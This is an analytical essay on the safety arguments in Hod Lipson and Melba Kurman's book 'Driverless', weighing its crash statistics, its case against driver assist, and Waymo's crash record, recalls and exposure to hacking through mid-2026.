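# Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman's "Driverless" on road safety, machine failure and crash ethics

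## What is the safety case in "Driverless"?

*Driverless: Intelligent Cars and the Road Ahead* is a 2016 book about self-driving cars by the roboticist Hod Lipson and the technology writer Melba Kurman. They argue that human drivers kill more than a million people a year, that software will soon drive better than people do, and that governments should therefore let software drive once it has been shown to be better by a set margin. They also argue that the transition is dangerous if it goes through the halfway technology most car makers favoured, where software steers while a person keeps watch.

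### The authors and the book

MIT Press published the book in September 2016. Lipson is a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University and directs its Creative Machines Lab. Lipson and Kurman had already written a book together on 3D printing (Farmer, 2016, *Our Driverless Future*).

They wrote for general readers. Savirimuthu (2016), in *Book Review*, found the book accessible to policymakers and the wider public. Parkin, in a review of *Driverless*, praised its explanation of artificial intelligence but thought it too much a roboticist's view of the world, short on sociology, philosophy and transport research. (That complaint fits Lipson better than Kurman, who is not a roboticist.)

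Safety comes up throughout the book's twelve chapters. Judging by the contents list on Barnes & Noble's *Driverless* page, the technical side of the safety case is mainly in chapter 5, "Creating Artificial Perception" (from page 85), and chapter 10, on deep learning (from page 197). The last chapter (from page 255) covers insurance and law.

### Driver assist, full autonomy and the "midlevel" gap

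Driver assist is automation that steers or brakes while a person watches the road, ready to take control. A driverless car does all the driving without relying on a person to take over. The Society of Automotive Engineers places both on a scale of six levels, from no automation to a car that can drive itself anywhere. The scale makes it easy to see driver assist as a step towards a driverless car, and car makers saw it that way in 2016. Google did not, and had built a prototype with no steering wheel.

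In an interview for Columbia Magazine, Jaffe (2016) asked Lipson why anyone believed that the full version was close, and Lipson answered by dividing driving into three levels of control. At the lowest, the car must hold a straight line and turn at the right angle, which mechanical engineers had solved long before. At the highest, it must find a route from New York to Washington, which any phone can do. The difficult part was what he called the "midlevel": going round obstacles, negotiating a junction, merging into traffic, and braking for a child who runs after a ball but not for a shadow.

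Older software handled this middle level with hand-written rules. But Lipson and Kurman write on page 89, in a passage Savirimuthu quotes, that without a reliable way to classify every object a car might meet, "it is impossible to write rules to guide the car's response". A camera delivers an array of numbers, none of them labelled "child". With deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, engineers don't have to write down what a child looks like. They feed the network huge quantities of footage from car cameras, and it learns the statistical patterns that separate a child from a cardboard box.

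Lipson's favourite argument for software drivers relies on the same method. A person gets one lifetime of driving experience, but a networked car, he told Columbia Magazine, could draw on a thousand lifetimes within a year because whatever one car records can train all the others. He also claimed that such cars will have experienced every possible situation, which no finite amount of driving can guarantee.

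The book is more cautious than the interview. Reviewing it for The New York Review of Books, Sue Halpern quotes Lipson and Kurman as saying that no robotic operating system had yet fully mastered reaction speed, reliability and better-than-human perception, and that the remaining work on perception "could prove to be a long haul".

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case that Lipson and Kurman make in the book and that Lipson made in interviews runs like this:

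1. Road deaths are enormous, at more than a million a year worldwide.
2. Human error causes most crashes.
3. Software avoids those errors, since its attention never lapses, and it improves with the pooled experience of a whole fleet.
4. Governments should therefore set a minimum level of safety and let driverless cars drive freely once they reach it. That level should be about twice as good as a human driver.
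5. Every week of delay after that point costs lives that software would have saved.

The second premise was widely accepted in 2016. Halpern, for one, attributed almost all of America's roughly six million yearly accidents to human error. But the second premise supports the third less strongly than it seems to, as the book's own evidence shows. According to Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, an excerpt from the book, Google's test cars had been in 17 minor collisions that were the fault of other drivers, and one, with a city bus, that was the fault of Google's software. Lipson and Kurman say the 17 happened because Google's cars drove too well, keeping so strictly to the rules that impatient people ran into them. Human error therefore caused each of those 17 crashes, and the software did not prevent them. Lipson and Kurman suggest, with some irony, that in the short run engineers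 should teach the cars to drive more carelessly and illegally, as people do.

### The death toll

Lipson told Columbia Magazine that cars kill 28,000 people a week. That is about 1.46 million a year, which is too high. The World Health Organization's count at the time was about 1.25 million a year, or 24,000 a week, and its 2023 status report on road safety put deaths in 2021 at about 1.19 million. *Driverless cars could make mass transit obsolete* (Ross, 2016) reports that Lipson gave a Seattle radio host a more accurate figure that October, 23,000 deaths a week. That is about 1.2 million a year, the same total as in getAbstract's *Driverless*, a summary of the book.

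The slip does little harm to the first premise, since 1.2 million deaths a year is still an enormous toll. It matters more for the fifth. Lipson said that "for every week we delay, another twenty-eight thousand people die", and used the figure to dismiss debates about whom a car should save in an unavoidable crash as silly. People do die at roughly that rate, but a week's delay would not cause all of those deaths. If every car in the world became driverless overnight and the new cars killed half as many people per mile, about 12,000 lives a week would be saved. Even that saving would come gradually, since Lipson said in the same interview that he expected the changeover to begin in about ten years and take another thirty.

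Arguing from the harm of delay is also open to a moral objection. A reply that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* compares driverless cars with a new cancer drug: a drug company whose trial kills a patient cannot escape the rules by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both sides compelling. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a pedestrian never agreed to join the trial. But drug regulators also weigh the harm of withholding a treatment that works, and Lipson wanted governments to notice this kind of harm.

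### Twice as good as a human

In an interview, Lipson set his threshold at 400,000 miles between collisions, which he described as twice as good as the average human. That implies a human average of one collision every 200,000 miles. He said "we", so Kurman presumably agreed. The factor of two also appears in getAbstract's summary of the book.

Lipson's baseline of one collision per 200,000 miles is about right if "collision" includes fairly minor ones. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles a year, according to a figure quoted in the book, and had a little over six million accidents. That is one accident per 500,000 miles, or one per 250,000 miles for each car if every accident involved two cars. Counting bumps that nobody reports would lower that figure further.

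Whether a fleet meets the threshold depends heavily on which collisions count. By the time of the Nautilus excerpt, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 18 collisions, or one every 72,000 miles, which is far short of the threshold. If only the collision caused by Google's software counts, the fleet exceeds the threshold threefold, but that result rests on a single event. Lipson called the matter "a fairly simple proposition", but he did not say in the interview which count he had in mind or how a regulator should weigh a scraped bumper against a death.

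Others found it harder to say how safe driverless cars should be before they are allowed on the roads. The US road-safety regulator issued guidelines on autonomous vehicles in the month the book came out, and according to RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016), officials, industry and the public were looking to them for an answer on whether the cars would be safe before they reached the roads. Earlier that year, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had discussed several possible thresholds. One was to allow the cars once they are safer than the average driver, which seems sensible but might tempt makers to build them only as safe as the rule requires. A lower threshold would bring the cars sooner and lead to more crashes at first, but other benefits, such as time freed for passengers, might outweigh that harm.

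Later proposals have set both lower and higher standards. Bryan Reimer of MIT, in Inside Science's *Can a New Algorithm Make Self-Driving Cars Safer?*, would accept an improvement of 5 to 10 percent at first, provided the requirement kept rising. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* argues that a tenfold standard is realistic, given the record that the driverless-taxi company Waymo now reports.

Lipson lowered his threshold from twice as good in Columbia Engineering's *Faculty Tech Talk*, held some time after the book appeared. He wanted the cars on the road the moment they were "as good as an average driver", which he called a pretty low bar. His reason was the third premise. If each car improves as more cars join the fleet, early deployment helps make the cars safe, and a demanding entry test slows that down. Even the higher threshold was only a minimum for entry, not a forecast of how safe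 the cars would become. Lipson told Ross that once software had taken over, the accident rate would "begin to approach zero".

### Why the authors reject driver assist

Lipson and Kurman think it is unsafe to introduce this promising software bit by bit, even though that seems like the cautious plan. The Nautilus excerpt gives their reasons at length. They grant that people and machines can share some tasks very well, as when a robotic arm makes a surgeon more precise. But they hold that sharing works only when each party has clear and constant duties, and driver assist passes the duties back and forth. The car drives until something unexpected happens, then beeps, and the person has to take over at the worst possible moment.

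One of the authors learned in naval officer training never to divide a critical task between two people, since each may assume the other will do it. Lipson and Kurman call this "split responsibility" and argue that driving is especially prone to it because driving is tedious. Bored drivers gladly give up the job, and some then pick up a phone or a book. Even those who don't may lose track of what is happening around the car and react late or wrongly. Over months or years, people who seldom drive also get worse at it. Better software makes all of these problems worse, because the emergencies left for the human are rarer and the human is less ready for them.

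In the fall of 2012, Google let several employees use self-driving Lexuses for the freeway part of their commute. It told them to pay attention the whole time and filmed them, but one turned around to search the back seat for a phone charger. Google later decided to build only cars that need no human help.

"Driverless" takes its main numbers from a Virginia Tech study sponsored by General Motors and the US Federal Highway Administration. The researchers recruited 12 people aged 25 to 34 from the Detroit area, paid them $80 each and had them drive on a test track for about three hours. The cars had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and braking, and software that kept them centred in the lane. The researchers asked the drivers to imagine a long trip, encouraged them to bring their phones, and supplied food, reading matter and entertainment. A team member rode along and watched a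 DVD, supposedly for homework.

With the lane software on, 58 percent of the drivers watched a DVD at some point and 25 percent read. Drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. The researchers estimated 3,325 glances of more than two seconds, or roughly three per driver every two minutes.

In a group of 12, though, 58 percent is seven people and 25 percent is three. Lipson and Kurman admit that the sample is small and call the study a starting point. The design matters as much as the sample size, because the researchers put distractions within reach, and a closed track with a relaxed researcher in the next seat may well have felt safer than a freeway. As Lipson and Kurman describe it, the study also measured distraction, not crashes, so Halpern goes too far when she writes in The New York Review of Books that overall safety on the road diminished. The study does support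 the conclusion that ordinary people, given capable lane-keeping and a good excuse, will often stop watching the road.

Lipson and Kurman conclude from this that there is a "tipping point" past which autonomous technologies "actually create more danger for human drivers rather than less". Halpern quotes this conclusion, their best-known on the subject. They do not say where the tipping point is. They ask the reader to imagine the same 12 drivers in an even more capable car, asleep or absorbed in email, when it suddenly hands back control. On this view, risk falls at first as automation increases, rises again as people stop paying attention, and falls for good only when no one needs to take over.

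In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot driver-assist system, hit the side of a truck at 74 miles an hour. The system had failed to detect the white trailer in bright sun. Lipson told Columbia Magazine that the crash demonstrated the risk of driver assist, and that a system which is "almost fully autonomous" is dangerously deceptive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later determined that Brown had not been engaged in driving. *Autonomous vehicles*, an article critical of the lack of federal rules, cites this finding as a problem that regulators left unaddressed. The finding fits Lipson's account of how such crashes happen, though one crash can't show how common they are.

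Lipson and Kurman's other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors (not the autopilot software, as the book says), the autopilot disconnected, and an unprepared crew mishandled the aircraft. But aviation fits their argument poorly, because airliners have kept both the automation and the pilots, and flying has become extraordinarily safe. In 2017 nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology. Reimer credits this record to people who work with automation and take on new responsibilities. Christopher Hart, a former chair of the NTSB, adds in the National Academies' *Driverless motor vehicles not yet ready for prime time* that all automation eventually fails, and that nobody can step in if a car has no controls.

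Lipson and Kurman have a fair answer to Reimer, which is that commuters, unlike pilots, are not trained professionals with defined duties. Hart's point is harder to answer, because removing the driver eliminates the handover only if the software can cope with its own failures.

Their case also treats driver assist as more uniform than it is. Automatic emergency braking steps in only when a driver errs, so it gives drivers no reason to stop paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2016 that such braking would prevent 700,000 rear-end crashes a year if every car had it. Koopman (2023), a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, told Congress that emergency braking improves safety but that nobody had shown automated steering does. The argument against driver assist is therefore strongest for systems that take over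 the dull, continuous part of driving, like Tesla's Autopilot and the lane-centring software at Virginia Tech.

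## Would software drivers save as many lives as the book expects?

Road data support the book's expectation better than some of the arguments made for it. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has run cars with nobody at the wheel for more than 270 million miles, and they have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. But this record comes from one company in a handful of cities without snow, and it is not yet enough to establish whether driverless cars kill fewer people.

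### Human error

The figure people usually quote for human error is 94 percent. It comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and looked for a "critical reason" in each. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, which is often the last failure in a chain. The investigators normally named one critical reason per crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings, such as an icy road, in another 2 percent.

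In the same document, NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash. Suppose a driver on a fast road with no crossing notices a pedestrian too late. The critical reason is the driver's failure to notice in time, and the statistic leaves out the speed limit and the missing crossing. Leah Shahum, who directs the road-safety group Vision Zero Network, says in Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) that the figure keeps communities from adopting road designs and policies that work. More harshly, Koopman advises readers to presume that anyone who uses the 94 percent talking point is an unreliable source, in one of the 2023 posts collected with Safe Autonomy's *My Automated Vehicle Safety Prediction for 2024* (2023).

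The figure is also little help in predicting what software would do in the driver's place. Of the crashes that NHTSA's investigators attributed to drivers, 41 percent involved a failure to notice something, 7 percent involved sleep or similar lapses, and 33 percent involved bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap. Software doesn't doze or look at a phone, but it can misjudge a gap.

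Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tried to estimate how much difference this makes in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). They reviewed more than 5,000 case files from the same NHTSA survey and sorted the drivers' mistakes into five groups: perceiving, predicting, planning, carrying out a manoeuvre, and being incapacitated. They then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving and had sensors that never failed, but took the same risks as people. Such cars would avoid the crashes that came purely from poor perception (23 percent) and those that involved an incapacitated driver (10 percent), or about a third of all crashes.

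PAVE, an industry coalition, replied the same day that the researchers had assumed away one of the main advantages of software, which is that engineers can program it never to speed or break traffic laws. PAVE (2020) added the 38 percent of crashes that the study blamed on such behaviour and arrived at 72 percent. (PAVE's statement describes the IIHS estimate as a share of road deaths, but it was a share of crashes.)

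The two sides' estimates differ more than their views do. The IIHS researchers said that cars could prevent many more crashes if designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience, but they doubted that designers would do so when passengers wanted to arrive sooner. Lipson and Kurman's ironic suggestion that engineers teach the cars to drive more carelessly would give up some of this benefit. The higher estimate holds only if cars stay cautious even when that annoys people.

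### How many miles would prove it?

Lipson wanted evidence that a driverless car could go 400,000 miles between collisions. If a fleet has *r* collisions per mile on average, and they happen independently, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* miles with no collisions, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For a regulator to be that confident that a fleet meets Lipson's threshold, the fleet would have to drive about 1.2 million miles without a collision.

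That distance is short enough that Google's fleet had already exceeded it by the time of the book. But the test is hard to pass, because a fleet that exactly meets the threshold would average three collisions in 1.2 million miles and has only a one-in-twenty chance of having none. A single collision raises the distance needed to about 1.9 million miles.

It is much harder to show that software drivers cause fewer deaths. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, and Nidhi Kalra of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) extends the calculation to other safety targets, some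 of which require hundreds of billions of miles. It concludes that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would need other kinds of evidence.

Lipson's proposed threshold is practical because collisions are common enough to count, but his argument is about deaths. A car that has half as many collisions will kill half as many people only if its collisions are as severe as a human driver's, and 1.2 million miles is too little driving to check that.

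A regulator would also have to define "collision" before using a human baseline. The national figures that Waymo gives for 2022 work out to one police-reported crash every 540,000 miles and one crashed vehicle every 304,000 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet's, because a fleet records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved. If about half of all crashes go unreported, as IIHS estimates, the human figure is closer to one crashed vehicle every 150,000 miles.

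The same problem arises with software drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024, over about 50 million miles of driving. That is one every 134,000 miles, far too many to pass Lipson's test. But most were trivial bumps and scrapes. If we count only the 64 serious enough that a reasonable person might have told the police, the rate falls to one every 780,000 miles, and the cars pass easily.

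Confusion over what counts as a crash may explain some of the more alarming claims. In 2023 Safe Autonomy cited then-unpublished work by the engineer Missy Cummings in which Waymo had about four times as many non-fatal crashes as average human drivers on comparable roads. Comparing every incident in Teoh and colleagues' data with only police-reported human crashes would also make Waymo look worse than people, by a factor of 1.8.

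### What a week's delay costs

Lipson's figure of 28,000 deaths for every week of delay was too high, but delay still does harm. Brad Templeton makes the case against delay more carefully in Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. New technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly until nearly everyone has it. Starting a year late delays that whole process by a year.

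If the adoption curve shifts one week later, each week saves only as many lives as the week before it would have saved on the original schedule. Over the whole changeover, these differences add up to one week's savings at full adoption. With 1.19 million deaths a year and cars that are twice as safe, that is at most about 11,400 lives, provided deaths fall in proportion to collisions. If the changeover takes thirty years at a steady pace, the loss is about 380 lives a year.

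Lipson could answer that he expected the accident rate to eventually approach zero, not stay at half the human rate. In that case, the deaths caused by a week's delay approach a full week's toll, about 22,800, still spread over decades. That is a good answer if a delay also postpones improvements in the software. Templeton thinks it would, because he expects the software to learn mostly from miles on real roads. If much of the improvement comes from simulation and faster computers, the cars that arrive a week late will be slightly better, and the delay will cause fewer deaths.

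More driving would also reduce the number of lives saved. Lipson told Columbia Magazine that driverless cars would increase the miles people travel because the cars are so convenient. He was talking about the environment, but the extra miles would affect safety too. If cars became twice as safe per mile and people traveled twice as far, the same number of people would die.

Even the corrected figure is a strong reason not to waste time. RAND's Kalra went further and argued that allowing cars that are *worse* than human drivers might save lives, if early use improved them fast enough. Templeton gives an extreme example in which a car 80 times as deadly as a human driver would kill about 100 people in its first 100 million miles, but a mature car that replaced a trillion miles of human driving would save about 10,000. He doesn't recommend such a car. He and Kalra warn that early deaths could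 provoke a backlash that stops development, and he concedes that the deaths would have been for nothing if the software never became safer than people.

Koopman objects that it is not enough for a driverless car to be as safe as a human driver on average. He thinks it must also avoid shifting harm onto vulnerable people and avoid driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person. A fleet could halve total deaths by protecting its passengers and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. The calculations about delay don't show this because they add all deaths together.

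He also calls the choice between software and drunk drivers a false dilemma. Safe Autonomy lists other ways to save lives, including automatic emergency braking, public transport and lower speed limits, and argues that spending tens of billions of dollars on driverless taxis is a poor way to improve road safety. I find this only partly convincing as an objection to the book, because most of the money is private and a city can lower its speed limits while Waymo tests its cars. But it weakens the claim that people who delay driverless cars are responsible for the deaths that follow.

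### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's analysts count crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires. They build the human baseline from police records and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

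Teoh and colleagues, who work independently of Waymo, used a different method on the smaller set of miles from 2021 to 2024. They read each incident's description, judged whether an ordinary person would have reported the incident, and compared the result with police-reported crashes across whole urban areas.

| Analysis | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
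|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

The agreement on injury crashes is reassuring because the two baselines are so different. In San Francisco, Waymo's analysts estimate that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Much of the difference probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards busy streets and its allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90 percent lower than the first baseline and 76 percent lower than the second. The results for all reportable crashes vary more by city. Teoh and colleagues found a 76 percent reduction in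 Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than humans in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes.

These reductions are much larger than the one-third reduction IIHS expected from better perception alone, even though Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that cautious driving matters, as PAVE said. Waymo's caution also did not lead to more crashes from behind, whereas Google's had seemed to. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often than human drivers, although with only 13 such crashes the difference could be chance.

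Waymo's figures also partly address Koopman's worry about vulnerable people. Injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians and 86 percent for cyclists, but the figures don't show whether the remaining risk falls more heavily on particular groups, such as children or disabled people.

Several features of these comparisons favor the cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Airbags deploy in empty cars too, so the airbag figures are a useful check. The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The comparisons also exclude freeways and snow. Both analyses rely on mileage that Waymo reports itself. Waymo is the only major driverless-taxi company that publishes its mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*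 (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Deaths remain the biggest uncertainty. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles, but the human rate in their data would predict only about 1.1 over that distance. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. Its total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Crashes that other people start make a record of no deaths hard to keep. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

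Joshua Kim, reviewing the book for Inside Higher Ed, wrote that driverless technology promises to be "orders of magnitude safer than human drivers". Taken literally, that means at least a hundredfold improvement, far more than Lipson's threshold of twice as safe. Waymo has had between five and six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about twenty times fewer serious ones. The figure for serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

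### Lipson's timetable

In 2016 Lipson told Columbia Magazine that the changeover to driverless cars would begin in about ten years and end in about forty, "meaning that by 2065 all cars will be autonomous", although forty years from 2016 is 2056. He expected the changeover to start in a few places and spread from there.

Lipson was right about the pattern and, if anything, too cautious about when it would start. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By July 2026, according to Waymo, anyone could hail one of its cars in more than ten cities, and it was preparing to run without drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Matei Ciocarlie, a Columbia colleague who joined Lipson at the Columbia Engineering talk, had predicted that a car able to handle every type of road would come more slowly than people believed. He was also right, as no car can yet drive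 itself under all conditions, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Lipson replied at the talk that the cars could save lives before they could handle the hardest cases, and Waymo's results in its chosen cities support him.

Driverless cars still do a tiny share of American driving. Waymo had nearly 4,000 driverless taxis to recall in June 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. All the driverless miles in Waymo's safety record total less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year. Its cars averaged roughly 150 million miles a year from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. That annual mileage would have to double more than 14 times to match all American driving, or about every two years and eight months to get there by 2065. Waymo has recently grown much faster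 than that, but by adding taxis in cities it chose, and most of the driving Lipson wanted to replace is done by people in cars they own.

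## What if the software fails or is hacked, and who pays?

Waymo's record shows that cars driven by software can crash less often than cars driven by people. But a driver who misreads a sign puts only one car in the wrong place, while a fleet runs on one program, so every car shares the program's mistakes and any weakness a hacker can use. Lipson and Kurman saw both dangers and treated them mainly as unfinished engineering work. They also wanted clear rules on who pays after a crash, which Britain has begun to write.

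### What does 99.999 percent mean?

In a sentence Halpern quotes in The New York Review of Books, Lipson and Kurman write that a driverless car's operating system needs to be 99.999 percent reliable. The quoted sentence doesn't give a unit for this figure, such as per mile or per trip.

A similar figure comes up in a dispute between the hacker George Hotz and Tesla's Elon Musk, which Savirimuthu places on pages 85 to 88. Hotz had converted an Acura to drive itself and claimed that ordinary people could build very accurate self-driving cars from kits. In extracts from the book's Chinese edition that a reader posted on Goodreads, Musk replies that making a machine-learning system 99 percent accurate is fairly easy, but reaching the 99.9999 percent that driving requires is very hard. A program that recognises dogs more than 99 percent of the time may still mistake a potted plant for a dog, and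 at 70 miles an hour that sort of error is serious.

Musk's figure allows a tenth as many errors as Lipson and Kurman's, but the unit makes a far bigger difference. Suppose that a car's camera takes 30 images a second, that the car averages 30 miles an hour, and that a typical trip is 10 miles. The average distance between errors is then:

| Accuracy measured per | 99% | 99.999% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
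| Camera image | 147 feet | 28 miles | 278 miles |
| Mile | 100 miles | 100,000 miles | 1 million miles |
| Trip | 1,000 miles | 1 million miles | 10 million miles |

Human drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, so 99.999999 percent of their miles are free of deaths. A car that made a fatal error once every 100,000 miles would be a thousand times as deadly. But misreading one image in 100,000 might be perfectly safe, because the car takes another image a thirtieth of a second later.

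Whatever makes a potted plant look like a dog in one image is usually still there in the next, so errors in successive images aren't independent. If they were, 99 percent accuracy per image would almost satisfy Musk, because the chance of getting three images in a row wrong would be 0.01³, or one in a million. Persistent errors matter most, and a percentage taken over single images doesn't count them separately.

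Lipson and Kurman also call it a common misconception that driverless cars need a nearly perfect record to be safe enough. This seems to contradict their 99.999 percent figure, but the two can be consistent if the percentage refers to something smaller than a mile. Lipson's threshold of 400,000 miles between collisions sounds much more modest, but it already requires 99.99975 percent of miles to be collision-free.

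### Corner cases

A corner case is a rare situation that the designers or the training data did not cover. In chapter 4, Lipson and Kurman ask the reader to imagine writing rules to guide a car through a busy junction, and they conclude that nobody could cover every situation. Arithmetic supports them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a junction, such as whether it is raining, whether the lights work and whether a cyclist is on the inside, combine into more than a million situations, and each further fact doubles the number.

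Objects can also confuse a program that relies on hand-written rules. Lipson and Kurman give the example of a cat sitting on a bicycle. A trained network would not be confused, because it picks out the cat's pointed ears and tail.

But deep learning doesn't help much with cases that are missing from the data. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that computers are "notoriously brittle" in situations they weren't trained on. By then, driverless taxis had run over charged fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street. More driving fills these gaps slowly. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up only about 27 times in all of Waymo's driving to the middle of 2026, and perhaps never twice in the same form.

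Sensors can have corner cases too. Some radar units discard stationary objects so that the road surface doesn't clutter the results. Lipson and Kurman warn that such a unit could mistake a car broken down under a bridge for part of the bridge.

Lipson and Kurman also worry about ordinary software faults. Conventional operating systems do little to isolate programs from one another, so one program's failure can crash the others. They imagine an instruction to open the throttle by 1 percent arriving as 100 percent, and they want cars to have error checking as good as an aircraft's.

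### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recent recalls are a good test of how well a fleet copes with such cases. In a software recall, the company reports the defect to NHTSA and sends the cars a corrected program, usually without a trip to a garage.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Investigators documented cases in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said it knew of no collisions and that the corrected software had reached the whole fleet by November 17. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction.

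That count doesn't prove that the correction failed, because Waymo was driving more miles as its fleet grew. A better test would compare how often its cars passed a stopped bus per mile before and after the change. The case still shows a limit to Lipson's argument that whatever one car records can train all the others. Waymo could send the correction to every car, as he said, but it could not be sure it worked until the cars met more school buses.

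Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis in June 2026 for a different reason. Their software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), and several taxis in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas. NHTSA said every recalled car had the fault. It was Waymo's fourth safety recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026).

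California's Department of Motor Vehicles also barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." It said three had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo filed one recall days later for closed freeway lanes and another for junctions where a person directs the traffic. It was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes, and said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with them.

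In 2016 Halpern had used almost the same situation to explain that artificial intelligence would teach a car to disregard a green light when a traffic officer in the road signals it to stop. School buses, roadworks and police officers are a normal part of driving for people, but they can still be corner cases for software if its training didn't cover them well enough. A car can break an important rule many times before anyone gets hurt, so these failures are compatible with Waymo's low injury rate and are a reason to look at more than crash counts.

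### Hacking a car and hacking a fleet

Lipson and Kurman expect driverless cars to be vulnerable to hacking and sabotage, as all software is. UM-Dearborn's *Building hack-resistant driverless cars* describes a 2015 experiment in which two hackers took remote control of an ordinary car, a Jeep Cherokee, at 70 miles an hour on a St. Louis freeway. They began with the climate control and radio and ended by cutting the transmission, leaving the driver to look for the shoulder.

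Lipson and Kurman trace the weakness to the network that connects a car's parts. The brakes, engine and sensors exchange messages over shared wiring, and each has to accept the others' messages as genuine. A malicious device on that network can break into the exchange and might take over the whole car. Lipson and Kurman want car makers to encrypt these messages and regret that such precautions were not routine in the industry. They suggest this may be partly because some owners like to tinker with their engines.

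The cars in a fleet run the same software and receive updates from the same source, so an intruder who gained control of that source, or found a flaw common to every car, could affect many cars at once. Fleets from different companies may also share a supplier. Nvidia's software will drive at least 25,000 Lucid taxis that the ride-hailing company Bolt plans for Europe, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026).

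Crash statistics are a poor guide to the risk of hacking because they describe crashes that happen one at a time, whereas an attack could cause many in a minute. By the middle of 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a fleet of nearly 4,000 cars, an attack that caused a serious crash for one car in 70 would cancel that benefit.

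Halpern calls hacking "an engineering problem, with an engineering solution". Good precautions include making cars refuse updates that lack the maker's digital signature, separating the brakes from anything with an outside connection, and enabling a car that loses contact to stop safely by itself. But a hacker, unlike a construction zone, changes behaviour to defeat the latest update. Security therefore needs continuing work, and a single test is a less reliable measure of a car's security than of its braking distance.

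News reports have not yet described a remote takeover of a driverless-taxi fleet. For The National's *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs* (2025), a reporter sat in a simulator at Georgia Tech while researchers measured how people react when a hacked car nearby behaves strangely. The lack of a known attack is only mildly reassuring, because fleets become more attractive targets as they grow.

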